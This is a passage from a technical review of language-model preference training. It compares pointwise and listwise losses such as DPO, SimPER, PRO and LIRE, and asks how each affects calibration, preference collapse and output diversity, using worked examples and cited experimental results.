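Research on search engines gives a clearer reason to expect pointwise losses to produce better-calibrated scores. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that give each document a score s, where σ(s) should equal the probability that the document is relevant. The pointwise sigmoid loss is lowest when this holds. The listwise softmax loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged but moves a predicted probability of 0.5 to 0.993.

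They trained the same network with several losses on three public datasets. The table shows the ECE of each.

| Loss | Family | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Pointwise | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.028 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Listwise | 0.550 | 0.247 | 0.956 |
| Softmax, rescaled afterwards | Listwise | 0.133 | 0.196 | 0.025 |
| Cross-entropy on shares of σ(s) | Listwise | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.025 |
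| Sigmoid plus shares of σ(s) | Combined | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.024 |

The softmax loss was always the worst calibrated, although it ranked documents better than the pointwise loss on two of the three datasets. Its calibration may be worse partly because Bai and colleagues kept the pointwise model with the best probability estimates and the listwise models with the best rankings.

Platt scaling, which fits σ(a · s + b) to the labels after training, easily removed most of the error. It brought the softmax scores close to the pointwise ones without changing the order of the documents. Another listwise loss, which replaces exp(s) with σ(s) when computing each document's share, was better calibrated than the pointwise loss on Yahoo. Comparing a whole list therefore doesn't itself cause poor calibration, which comes from using softmax or another loss that stays the same when every score shifts by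 the same amount.

Replacing exp(s) with σ(s) also makes the two kinds of loss compatible. With relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the sigmoid loss is minimised by gaps of 2.20 between neighbouring scores and the softmax loss by gaps of 0.59 and 1.61, so no set of scores minimises both. With σ(s), the shares match the targets whenever each σ(s) equals its own probability, so one set of scores minimises both losses. The combined loss gave the best rankings on all three datasets.

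These results only partly apply to language models, because a policy's score also determines how often it writes a response. Suppose 90% of raters approve of one good response, 80% approve of another, and beta is 0.05. The calibrated scores under the sigmoid loss are 2.20 and 1.39, and reaching them multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second by about 11 million. Under the softmax loss, the target factor is about 11. The pointwise loss therefore predicts rater approval with better calibration, but its target policy is far more concentrated.

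### Perplexity as a training target

One preference-training method optimises confidence directly. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, treat the inverse of perplexity as the model's confidence in a response. This number, p(y), is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

−p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)

and has no beta and no reference policy. SimPER trains on pairs, but each response has its own term, so by Gao and colleagues' criterion the loss is pointwise. The push on a response's average log-probability per token equals p(y) itself. A preferred response with a perplexity of 2 gets a push of 0.5, and one with a perplexity of 10 gets 0.1. Training therefore reinforces most strongly the preferred responses that the policy already finds likely.

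Xiao, Yuan and colleagues argue that SimPER is mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates on the main part of the distribution of preferred responses and neglects the rest, whereas supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over all of it. To simplify the proof, they drop the averaging over tokens, which changes which policy minimizes the loss. Suppose that a prompt's data contain only preferred responses, 60% of them A and 40% B. Without the averaging, the loss is lowest when the policy always writes A. If the averaging is kept and each response is 100 tokens long, the loss is lowest when the policy writes A 60.1% of the time, almost exactly as under supervised fine-tuning. Any narrowing in practice would have to come from uneven updates during training or from the rejected responses.

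On held-out data, perplexity under SimPER peaked about 1 point lower than under SimPO on a Mistral model and about 2 points lower on a Llama model. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues infer that SimPER's responses are more predictable and coherent. But held-out perplexity measures how well a policy predicts text from another source, not how varied or consistent the policy's own responses are.

### Coherent and narrow

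In this debate, "coherent" can mean either that a response is fluent and makes sense or that a policy's answers agree from sample to sample. Low entropy guarantees only agreement. For example, a policy that keeps repeating one word has almost no entropy, but its output is nonsense. A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two samples give the same answer, which is the sum of the squared answer probabilities.

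A model may answer one wording of a question consistently but answer differently when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. That share can rise because the chat model varies less on any single wording, so it doesn't prove that rewording changed the chat model's answers more.

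A policy is narrow if it leaves out acceptable answers. Coverage, the share of m acceptable answers that appear at least once in n samples, has an expected value of

(1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where pᵢ is the probability of acceptable answer i. Whether low coverage is a fault depends on the question. The next table compares a concentrated policy with a spread-out one on three prompts, using ten samples.

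| Prompt | Concentrated policy | Coverage | Spread-out policy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 25? | 42: 98%; wrong answers: 2% | 100% | 42: 60%; wrong answers: 40% | 100% |
| What is causing this patient's chest pain? | Three live candidates: 98%, 1%, 1% | 40% | Same candidates: 60%, 30%, 10% | 87% |
| Should voting be compulsory? | Yes: 98%; no: 2% | 59% | Yes: 50%; no: 50% | Over 99% |

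For the sum, the concentrated policy is simply better. It has one acceptable answer to find, and spreading probability only adds mistakes.

In the diagnosis example, suppose the three candidates are the cause in 60%, 30% and 10% of such patients. The concentrated policy is then overconfident as well as narrow, because it gives 98% probability to a diagnosis that is right 60% of the time. A doctor who sampled it ten times would probably never see the other two diagnoses.

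Agreement can mislead in the opposite direction here. Two samples from the spread-out policy agree only 46% of the time, although a doctor should consider every answer it gives. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains models so that agreement between samples tracks correctness, and it allows a question to have a set of acceptable answers. When the set contains several distinct answers, two correct samples can still disagree.

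The question of whether voting should be compulsory has no correct answer to calibrate against, but a researcher can instead compare a language model's answers with the range of views people hold. If the public is evenly divided, a model that argues for "yes" 98% of the time is narrow, even if its arguments are fluent and consistent.

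## The argument that pointwise training concentrates probability

The case for the hypothesis is an argument about where probability goes during training. It has four premises:

1. A pointwise loss raises the probability of a good response without regard to the alternatives.
2. Because probabilities sum to one, raising that response takes probability from everything else.
3. The training data contain only a few of the good responses to each prompt, so the good responses they leave out lose probability.
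4. A list contains several acceptable responses, so training on the list preserves them.

Amin (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, defends a claim close to this argument's premise about missing responses, and Sun and colleagues' argument for listwise targets is close to its premise about lists. Each premise can hold or fail separately, and a small example helps show which of them matter.

### A worked example

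Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. When raters are asked for their favourite, 50% choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and their full rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The results below are derived from the formulas, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that training reaches the optimum.

Imitation trains the policy on every rater's first choice. On average, it changes each response's logit (the raw score behind its probability) in proportion to the response's share of the data minus its current probability. The average change is zero for all three responses only when the policy writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, which are their shares of the data.

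Listwise DPO fits the scores so that exp(s), divided by its sum over the list, matches the first choices. Each score must therefore equal log p plus a constant, where p is the share of raters who choose that response. The policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(s/β) and rescaled. Since the reference is uniform here, the result is

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/β)

With beta at 1, the policy matches the raters' shares. With beta at 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power, which gives 0.000977 for A, 0.0000059 for B and 0.0000001 for C before rescaling.

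Reward maximisation with a KL penalty has the same solution if the reward is log p, because exp(log p/β) also equals p^(1/β). A pointwise policy gradient can optimise this objective, since it needs only the reward of each sampled response.

| Training | Family | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating every first choice | Pointwise | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| Imitating only the most popular response | Pointwise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
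| Maximising reward, β = 1 | Pointwise | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| Maximising reward, β = 0.1 | Pointwise | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| Listwise DPO, β = 1 | Listwise | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| Listwise DPO, β = 0.1 | Listwise | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.04 |

Pairwise DPO gives the same results as listwise DPO. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a 62.5% preference for A over B among these raters implies a score gap of 0.51, the same gap that the full rankings imply. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 cuts the expected coverage of ten samples from 95% to 35%, while changing the number of responses compared does not affect coverage.

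This example understates how much real training concentrates probability, because its reference policy is uniform. Developers usually fine-tune by imitation first, so the reference policy might already write the three responses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Preference training with beta at 1 would then count the same preferences twice and give 66%, 24% and 11%. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows more generally that if the reference policy matches how people respond, any reward that differs between those human responses moves the optimal policy away from the human distribution.

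### Whether a pointwise loss ignores the alternatives

Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of a chosen response a weight of 1. Suppose a prompt has twenty good answers and an update trains on one of them. The weight is the same whether the policy writes each of the other nineteen 5% of the time or never writes them. A pointwise method cannot reduce an answer's weight to account for the other good answers.

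That is true of a single update, but the average over many updates depends on the alternatives. If the policy in the example drifts to 60%, 24% and 16%, the average push under imitation becomes −0.10 for A, +0.06 for B and +0.04 for C. Every update on A still raises A, but the updates on B and C together now lower it by more. These updates limit A's probability as long as B and C appear in the data. In a pointwise policy gradient, the policy's mean reward plays a similar role.

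A result about DPO weakens the contrast between the families. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) proves that the DPO loss, when averaged over all possible pairs instead of a sample of them, has the same gradient as the sum of two parts.

The first part is −β times the average of w(y) · log π(y), where w(y) is the chance that y beats a randomly drawn response, minus one half. In the example, with responses drawn uniformly, w is +0.113 for A, −0.008 for B and −0.105 for C. This part has a separate term for each response, and it is the only part that depends on the raters' preferences.

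The second part contains no labels and pulls the scores back together. For each pair, it measures the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(score gap). The divergence is 0 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 at a gap of 1, 0.43 at a gap of 2 and 1.33 at a gap of 4.

DPO therefore combines a pointwise signal with a comparative restraint on the scores. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that w(y) is itself a win rate against other responses, and that pointwise training lacks this restraint. The reply holds for KTO, which pushes the score of a mostly approved response up without limit, but not for the squared-error and sigmoid losses, which have finite targets of their own when the labels are not absolute. The restraint also affects probabilities only through the scores, so they can still become concentrated. With beta at 0.1, DPO in the worked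 example settles on a policy that writes A 99.4% of the time.

### Where the extra probability comes from

Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others. If each response has its own logit and training raises only A's logit, taking A from 50% to 60%, then B falls from 30% to 24% and C from 20% to 16%. B and C keep the same ratio, and both become less likely even if they are good responses.

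The same arithmetic applies to listwise and pairwise losses, which also push down particular responses. With three equally probable responses A, B and C, an imitation step on A pushes A's logit by +0.67 and the other two by −0.33 each. Leaving aside the factor beta, a Plackett-Luce step on the ranking A, B, C pushes the logits by +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83. The ranking raises B's logit instead of lowering it, but it lowers C's much more than imitation does, even if C is an acceptable answer that happened to come last.

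Responses in a real network share parameters rather than having separate logits, so an update that raises one response can also raise similar ones, including paraphrases that appear nowhere in the data. Sharing parameters can also do harm. Guo and colleagues cite work that traces the fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO partly to the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two responses in a pair. The arithmetic alone therefore can't determine how much probability an alternative loses, because that depends on how closely it resembles the responses that training raises or lowers.

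### What the data leave out

Amin calls training on a single response per prompt a "mode lottery", where a mode is one distinct kind of good answer. If a prompt has three modes, a dataset with one response per prompt shows the model only one of them. Training then emphasises whichever modes happened to be drawn. This is probably the best support for the hypothesis, because only pointwise losses can use such data.

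One objection is that a model trained by imitation reproduces the spread of its data if the data are varied enough. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), pretraining with a cross-entropy loss on diverse text teaches a model the distribution of that text, and the distribution collapses later, during preference alignment. Cross-entropy training on text is pointwise by Gao and colleagues' criterion, so a pointwise loss helps produce the variety that alignment then reduces.

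The direction of the KL divergence helps to explain the difference. Imitation minimises forward KL, the divergence from the data to the policy, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that occurs in the data. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, the divergence from the policy to its target. For example, suppose the target probabilities of responses A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a policy writes A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% of the time and never C. The forward KL is infinite, but the reverse KL is only 0.22. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to reverse KL.

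A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so under either divergence, as in the worked example. The direction of the divergence matters when the policy can't match the target or training stops early. The direction differs between imitation and reward maximisation, but it doesn't distinguish pointwise from listwise training, since imitation and PPO are both pointwise.

Developers may not need several responses to each prompt if many prompts are alike. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a French river in slightly different words, and the data contain one answer to each request. If the network treats the requests as the same question, it learns the distribution of the 1,000 answers. If it can tell the requests apart and trains for long enough, it can memorise the answer to each wording. With answers split 50/30/20, memorising cuts the average loss from 1.03 to zero, so continued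 training favours it. This account fits Amin's finding that keeping several responses per prompt helped most when the responses were diverse and the prompts had little redundancy.

Amin finds that keeping a random subset of the available responses is unbiased, whereas selecting by reward can cause lasting mode collapse. This can happen quickly. Suppose a policy produces responses A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A developer samples four responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, where A ranks above B and B above C. The kept response is A 93.8% of the time, B 6.1% and C 0.2%. Training the policy to imitate the kept responses gives it those probabilities, and a second round raises A to 99.998%. Both rounds use an ordinary imitation loss, so the narrowing comes from the selection.

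Listwise training can also lead to memorisation. If the data contain one fixed ranking per prompt, the Plackett-Luce loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores widen, so no finite gap minimises it. For three responses ranked A, B, C, with beta at 1, a uniform reference policy and equal gaps between neighbouring scores, A's share of the three responses' total probability is 67% at a gap of 1, 95% at a gap of 3 and 99.3% at a gap of 5. In the limit, the policy produces only A out of the three, as it would after memorising a single example. The loss is minimised at finite scores only if the rankings disagree, for example if some put B above A and some put C above B. A dataset with one ranking of eight responses per prompt contains more alternatives than a dataset with one response, but the loss does not reward keeping probability on the seven lower-ranked responses.

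Losses that compare responses can also lower the probability of responses outside the data. Guo and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that keeps the label-free part of the loss over all possible responses. At its optimum, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses change by the same factor. Suppose that A and B start at 10% each, and eight unlabelled responses share the other 80%. If training multiplies A's probability relative to the unlabelled responses by five and divides B's by five, the combined probability of the unlabelled responses falls from 80% to 61%. Each loses about a quarter of its probability, regardless of its quality.

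### What a list protects

A list can hold information that no collection of single responses or pairs contains. *MoPLEx* gives an example with two equally large groups of raters. In one case, the first group ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the second ranks them B, A, D, C. In the other case, the groups rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Data limited to rankings of three or fewer of the responses is identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires rankings of all four.

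Rankings of at most 2k − 1 responses are not enough to identify a mixture of k Plackett-Luce models. In a synthetic test with a small Qwen model, sorting raters into three or four groups using only pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing, while longer rankings recovered the groups. Long rankings can therefore be essential for a developer who wants a model that can still produce each group's favourite response, but this benefit comes from fitting a mixture rather than a single Plackett-Luce model.

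Losses that pass the shift test do not determine the absolute probabilities of the listed responses, which Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. For a single policy, this is a problem for the premise that training on a list preserves the responses in it.

We can see what this allows by adding a fourth response, D, to the worked example. D stands for every response that isn't on the list, and the reference policy gives each of the four a probability of 25%.

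| Policy | A | B | C | D (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Second | 5% | 3% | 2% | 90% |

The listed responses have the same ratios in both policies, so the Plackett-Luce loss with beta set to 1 is also the same. Guo and colleagues expect real training to drift towards policies like the second. A fine-tuned model starts with far more probability on sensible responses than on nonsense, and forgetting tends to reduce that gap. Once the score differences are large enough, DPO's gradient nearly vanishes and does little to restore the lost probability.

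To fix this, Guo and colleagues restore the label-free part of the loss, which ordinary DPO estimates from labelled pairs alone. Summing over every possible response is impossible, so they treat all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", much like D in the table. Its probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. The label-free part then compares A with D as well as with B and C. For A and D, its value is 0.06 under the first policy and 0.81 under the second, so the two policies no longer have equal losses. Guo and colleagues call the method proximalized preference optimization (PRO). It is unrelated to Song and colleagues' preference ranking optimization, which has the same abbreviation.

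Guo and colleagues tested the method by training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. As DPO training went on, responses grew much longer and the win rate fell sharply. Both stayed roughly level under the new method, whether it used pairs or single labelled responses. KTO should not have likelihood underdetermination, yet its average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate dropped by 6.64%. Length is only an indirect sign of lost probability, but they also report that their method raised the probability of preferred responses during training.

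These results partly support the hypothesis, because a comparative loss needed an extra term to keep the probability of its listed responses from falling. They also count against it, because the term works equally well with pointwise labels and maintains the probability of the listed responses, not their variety.

LIRE, the listwise method from Zhu and colleagues, is a clearer counterexample. It maximises the average reward, which is linear in the responses' shares of the list. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, moving one percentage point from B to A always adds 0.004 to the average, however small B's share is.

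LIRE's optimum therefore puts 100% on A, the same as imitating only the most popular response. Zhu and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their formula. They apply a softmax to the rewards before training, which changes the gaps between the rewards but not their order, so the optimum stays the same. The temperature T doesn't change the optimum either, because it affects only how log-probabilities translate into shares.

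### Preference collapse and matching regularisation

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a policy practically disregards a minority preference. Their starting point is a prompt on which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other. A policy that maximises reward with no penalty always writes the first. With the usual KL penalty, the exact RLHF solution sets the odds between two responses:

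π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [P(A preferred)/P(B preferred)]^(1/β)

The formula allows collapse in two ways. If the reference policy is neutral, beta is 0.1 and 70% of raters prefer A, the odds are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy writes A 99.98% of the time. If beta is 1 but the reference policy favours A by 99 to 1, the policy writes A 97.7% of the time even when 70% of raters prefer B. Both happen with a perfect reward model, and replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

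Xiao, Li and colleagues attribute the collapse mostly to the reference policy. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and from the older OPT (1.3 billion). The reference policy's preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the cause is response length, because each added token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens is about a million times as likely as one of 120. This ratio may be unrelated to how likely the policy is to express each view, because it can word the longer response's view in many other ways. Collapse between two particular texts is therefore weaker evidence of a narrow policy than collapse between two kinds of answer.

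Their solution is to replace the penalty with one whose optimum matches the raters. Let R(π) be a term added to each response's reward, so that the policy maximises the sum of πᵢ · (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)). At the optimum,

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) = constant

If the policy matches the raters, then rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this shows that the derivative of π · R(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

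R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms in C₁ and C₂ add the same total for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy, so the policy should maximise its reward plus its entropy, each with a weight of 1. This is the standard RLHF objective with beta set to 1 and a uniform reference policy, which is why that case matched the raters in the worked example.

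The plain version fails on real text. OPT trained with it had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and some of Llama 2's answers were a single word repeated over and over. It fails because there are so many possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. For the meaningless sequences to have less total probability than one good response, their rewards would have to be about 108 lower than that response's reward. A reward model fitted to ordinary text is unlikely to give such low rewards.

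Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability is at or above a threshold α, and keep a KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Whole responses are never that probable, so the method presumably applies the threshold to single tokens. The proof concerns whole responses, so it may not apply to the method.

They trained both models on Anthropic's dialogue data with PPO. They measured how closely the policy's preference within each pair of responses matched the reward model's, using KL divergence. The conditional method lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

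Better matching did not bring higher entropy, however. Xiao, Li and colleagues reported lower entropy than under standard RLHF in all 18 settings they tried, and suggest that the method concentrates on responses above the threshold. For Llama 2 with β at 1 and α at 0.3, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF. Judging by their size, these figures are probably averages per token. Responses in this setting averaged 254 tokens, compared with 108 under standard RLHF, so entropy over the whole response may have risen simply because responses were longer. The experiment is therefore inconclusive at best about whether matching restores variety.

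Later work separates the two jobs that beta does in standard RLHF. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the entropy its own weight, α, and uses beta only for the pull towards the reference policy. The α here is unrelated to the threshold above. The optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

Suppose the reference policy in the worked example is already 50/30/20 and beta is 0.1. A model trained with standard RLHF then writes A 99.6% of the time. A model trained with α at 1 and the same beta writes the three responses 52%, 29% and 19% of the time. A developer can therefore reduce the reference policy's influence without sharpening preferences or switching from pointwise to listwise training.

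The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the term preference collapse more broadly, for any concentration of probability on a few high-reward outputs under strong optimisation. One remedy it describes is to fit several reward functions whose combined choices match the population's, train a policy for each, and sample from the mixture. The mixture can preserve disagreement even if each policy is narrow.

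### How data, beta and stopping time decide the outcome

The premise that probabilities sum to one is always true, but it applies to every loss. The other premises hold only under certain conditions.

The effect of the data depends on whether they contain alternative responses in realistic proportions. Pointwise imitation narrows a policy, as the hypothesis predicts, when each prompt has one response or only its highest-rated ones, similar prompts are rare, and the model trains long enough to memorise the responses. Imitating many varied responses avoids this, even if the objective never compares them. Listwise training preserves probability on lower-ranked responses only if the labels reflect raters' disagreement. Even then, it preserves only the responses' probabilities relative to one another, unless another term in the objective fixes their absolute level.

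Beta can override all of this in methods that use it. In the worked example, A's probability under either DPO or reward maximisation is 50% with beta at 1, 66% at 0.5, 92% at 0.2 and 99.4% at 0.1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version for strategies in reinforcement learning. The probability that the optimal policy puts on the best strategy gets arbitrarily close to 100% as the reward gap between that strategy and the runner-up grows relative to beta. The proof covers the KL penalty and one other divergence.

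*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. Both theorems are correct despite their apparently opposite conclusions, because they define collapse differently. In the worked example, C keeps a nonzero probability when beta is 0.1, but it appears only about once in 10,000 samples, which is too rare to help a user who wants to see the alternatives.

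Stopping training early leaves the policy broader. With beta at 0.1, listwise DPO in the example needs a score gap of only 0.51 between A and B. If training stops when all the gaps are half their final size, the policy writes A 92% of the time instead of 99.4%. Xiao, Li and colleagues object that early stopping only reduces the bias, because the target is still biased.

Without a KL penalty, long training can remove a response even if it is as good as the one that remains. Suppose A and B both earn a reward of 1, C earns 0, and the policy starts at 50%, 30% and 20%. The exact policy gradient is +0.10 for A's logit and +0.06 for B's, because each gradient is proportional to the response's current probability. When C has fallen to 1%, A is at 78% and B at 21%, and when C reaches 0.1%, A is at 90% and B at 10%. The averaged pointwise policy gradient and LIRE with T at 1 follow the same equations,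 so this drift occurs in both pointwise and listwise training. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps A and B at their original ratio of 5 to 3. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned policies often settle on a few outcomes even when others are equally rewarding.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that output diversity keeps declining during policy-gradient training without a KL penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable, but it lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A larger beta preserved more diversity but made it less likely that at least one of eight attempts was correct.

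## Experiments on how widely trained models spread their answers

A direct test of the hypothesis would train copies of one model on the same lists of responses, with the same beta and number of steps, and change only the loss from pointwise to listwise. It would then measure entropy, coverage or calibration. Liu and colleagues' comparison of seven losses comes close but measures only win rates. The main experiments on spread instead change the number of responses per prompt, the number of answers in one output, or the loss together with the data it uses, but they can still test separate premises of the argument.

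### Several responses per prompt

Amin tests what happens when the training data leave out good responses. The main runs fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on K responses to each of N prompts, with K between 1 and 16, and minimise the average imitation loss:

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ −log π(yᵢⱼ|xᵢ)

Every run uses this pointwise loss, whatever the value of K, so the experiment tests the data, not the loss.

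The most complete results come from Gold, an instruction-following dataset with 64 candidate responses per prompt. After training on 800 prompts, each model wrote 16 answers to each test prompt. Coverage in this experiment is the average similarity between each held-out response and the closest of the 16 answers. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity among the 16 answers.

| Responses kept per prompt | Loss on held-out responses | Coverage | Diversity | Best reward among 16 answers |
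|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at random | 1.556 | 0.786 | 0.301 | 10.63 |
| 16, at random | 1.441 | 0.803 | 0.287 | 8.30 |
| 1, highest reward | 1.602 | 0.776 | 0.259 | 13.04 |
| 16, highest reward | 1.483 | 0.796 | 0.240 | 11.15 |
| 16, chosen for variety | 1.446 | 0.805 | 0.333 | 8.43 |

Training on sixteen random responses per prompt instead of one cut perplexity on other people's held-out responses from 4.74 to 4.22. The loss also fell in six other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Coverage rose slightly, but the diversity of the model's own answers did not, at 0.308 with two responses per prompt and 0.287 with sixteen.

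The method of choosing training responses affected diversity more than the number of responses did. A model trained on one random response per prompt gave more varied answers than a model trained on the sixteen with the highest reward. This supports the earlier argument that selecting responses by reward makes a policy's answers less varied, even under a plain imitation loss.

The best reward fell as the number of random responses grew. Small language models, such as versions of Pythia, generated Gold's responses, so a stronger model trained to reproduce their full range may learn to write worse answers.

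All the runs had the same number of training steps, so each response was repeated far more often when the model had one response per prompt than when it had sixteen. Amin considers this design conservative because the single-response model gets more passes over its data. But the repetition may have encouraged memorisation, in which case part of the benefit of sixteen responses comes from repeating each one less.

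Another experiment also varied the wording of the prompt. It used MOSAIC-1K, a set of 1,000 tasks with four wordings of each prompt and four responses to each wording.

| Wordings per task | Responses per wording | Loss on held-out responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.691 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.622 |
| 4 | 1, different for each wording | 1.616 |
| 4 | 1, nearly the same for each wording | 1.630 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.566 |

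Four wordings of a prompt, each with a different response, worked as well as one wording with four responses, which fits the earlier point that similar prompts can substitute for several responses to one prompt. Four wordings with nearly identical responses still gave 81% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from something other than distinct responses. This supports a weaker claim than Amin's conclusion that repeated prompts help only when they bring distinct responses.

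### How many responses to collect

Amin also derives a rule for the best number of responses. The average loss on a training set is an estimate of the loss on all possible prompts and responses, and its variance has two parts:

V_prompt/N + V_response/(N · K)

V_prompt measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and V_response how much the loss differs among responses to the same prompt. More responses shrink only the second part. If a prompt costs C_p and a response costs C_r, a budget B pays for N = B/(C_p + K · C_r) prompts. Substituting this for N gives a variance of

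(V_prompt + V_response/K) · (C_p + K · C_r)/B

Multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. One, V_prompt · C_r · K, grows with K, and the other, V_response · C_p/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K* = √[(V_response/V_prompt) · (C_p/C_r)]

On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, V_response is 1.10 times V_prompt. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt is √11, or about 3.3. On the preference dataset UltraFeedback, V_response is 0.136 times V_prompt, and the best number at the same cost ratio is about 1.2. In a simulation with known variances, the rule predicted a best number of 5.3, and the lowest loss occurred at six to eight.

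The tests on language models support only the part of the rule that concerns the variance ratio. Adding a second random response reduced the loss by 10.1% on CodeContests, 2.6% on Gold, 1.8% on the dialogue dataset Nectar and 1.3% on UltraFeedback, so the gains were largest where responses varied most. But these runs kept the number of prompts fixed and did not account for the cost of the second response. If a prompt cost ten times as much as a response, the rule would recommend a single response for UltraFeedback, because two are better than one only when V_response/V_prompt exceeds 2 · C_r/C_p, or 0.2.

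The rule also concerns the accuracy of a loss estimate, so following it won't necessarily produce a policy with more varied output. A lower loss doesn't guarantee more solved problems either. On CodeContests, the share of problems with at least one correct program in 16 attempts was 14% after training on one random response, 17% after two and 13% after four. The test set had 100 problems, so these results differ by at most four problems.

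### Several answers in one output

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for one correct answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to reason once and then list K different answers. The reward is the number of correct answers, but a list with duplicates earns nothing.

An example shows why this changes what the model learns. Suppose a patient's symptoms leave three possible diagnoses, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only one is right. A model that names one diagnosis gets the highest average reward, 0.60, by always naming the most likely one. If it named each diagnosis as often as that diagnosis is right, it would average only 0.46. A model that names two diagnoses averages 0.90 by listing the two most likely, so naming the second most likely diagnosis now adds to the reward.

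Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in both ways with the same version of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Both methods are therefore listwise by Gao and colleagues' criterion, so the experiment cannot be used to compare pointwise with listwise training. It does show that a model trained with a listwise update still gives a narrow range of answers when the reward is for one answer.

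The next table compares three ways of getting three answers from a model on two tasks. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses may count as correct. In MBPP, it writes short Python programs, which count as different if their structure differs.

| Task | Training and prompt | Answers that were correct | Answers that were distinct | Tokens used | Accuracy of one answer |
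|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 62% | 62% | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Trained for one answer, asked for a list | 67% | 99% | 695 | 42% |
| Diagnosis | Trained for lists | 79% | 100% | 677 | 42% |
| Programs | Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 33% | 70% | 512 | 29% |
| Programs | Trained for one answer, asked for a list | 32% | 64% | 695 | 35% |
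| Programs | Trained for lists | 45% | 99% | 235 | 49% |

The figures for correct and distinct programs are Puri and colleagues' average counts divided by three. They use "coverage" to mean the share of the model's answers that are correct, rather than the share of all correct answers that the model finds. Accuracy on diagnoses presumably uses a stricter standard than the third column, because a list could hardly be 79% correct if its first entry were right only 42% of the time by the same standard.

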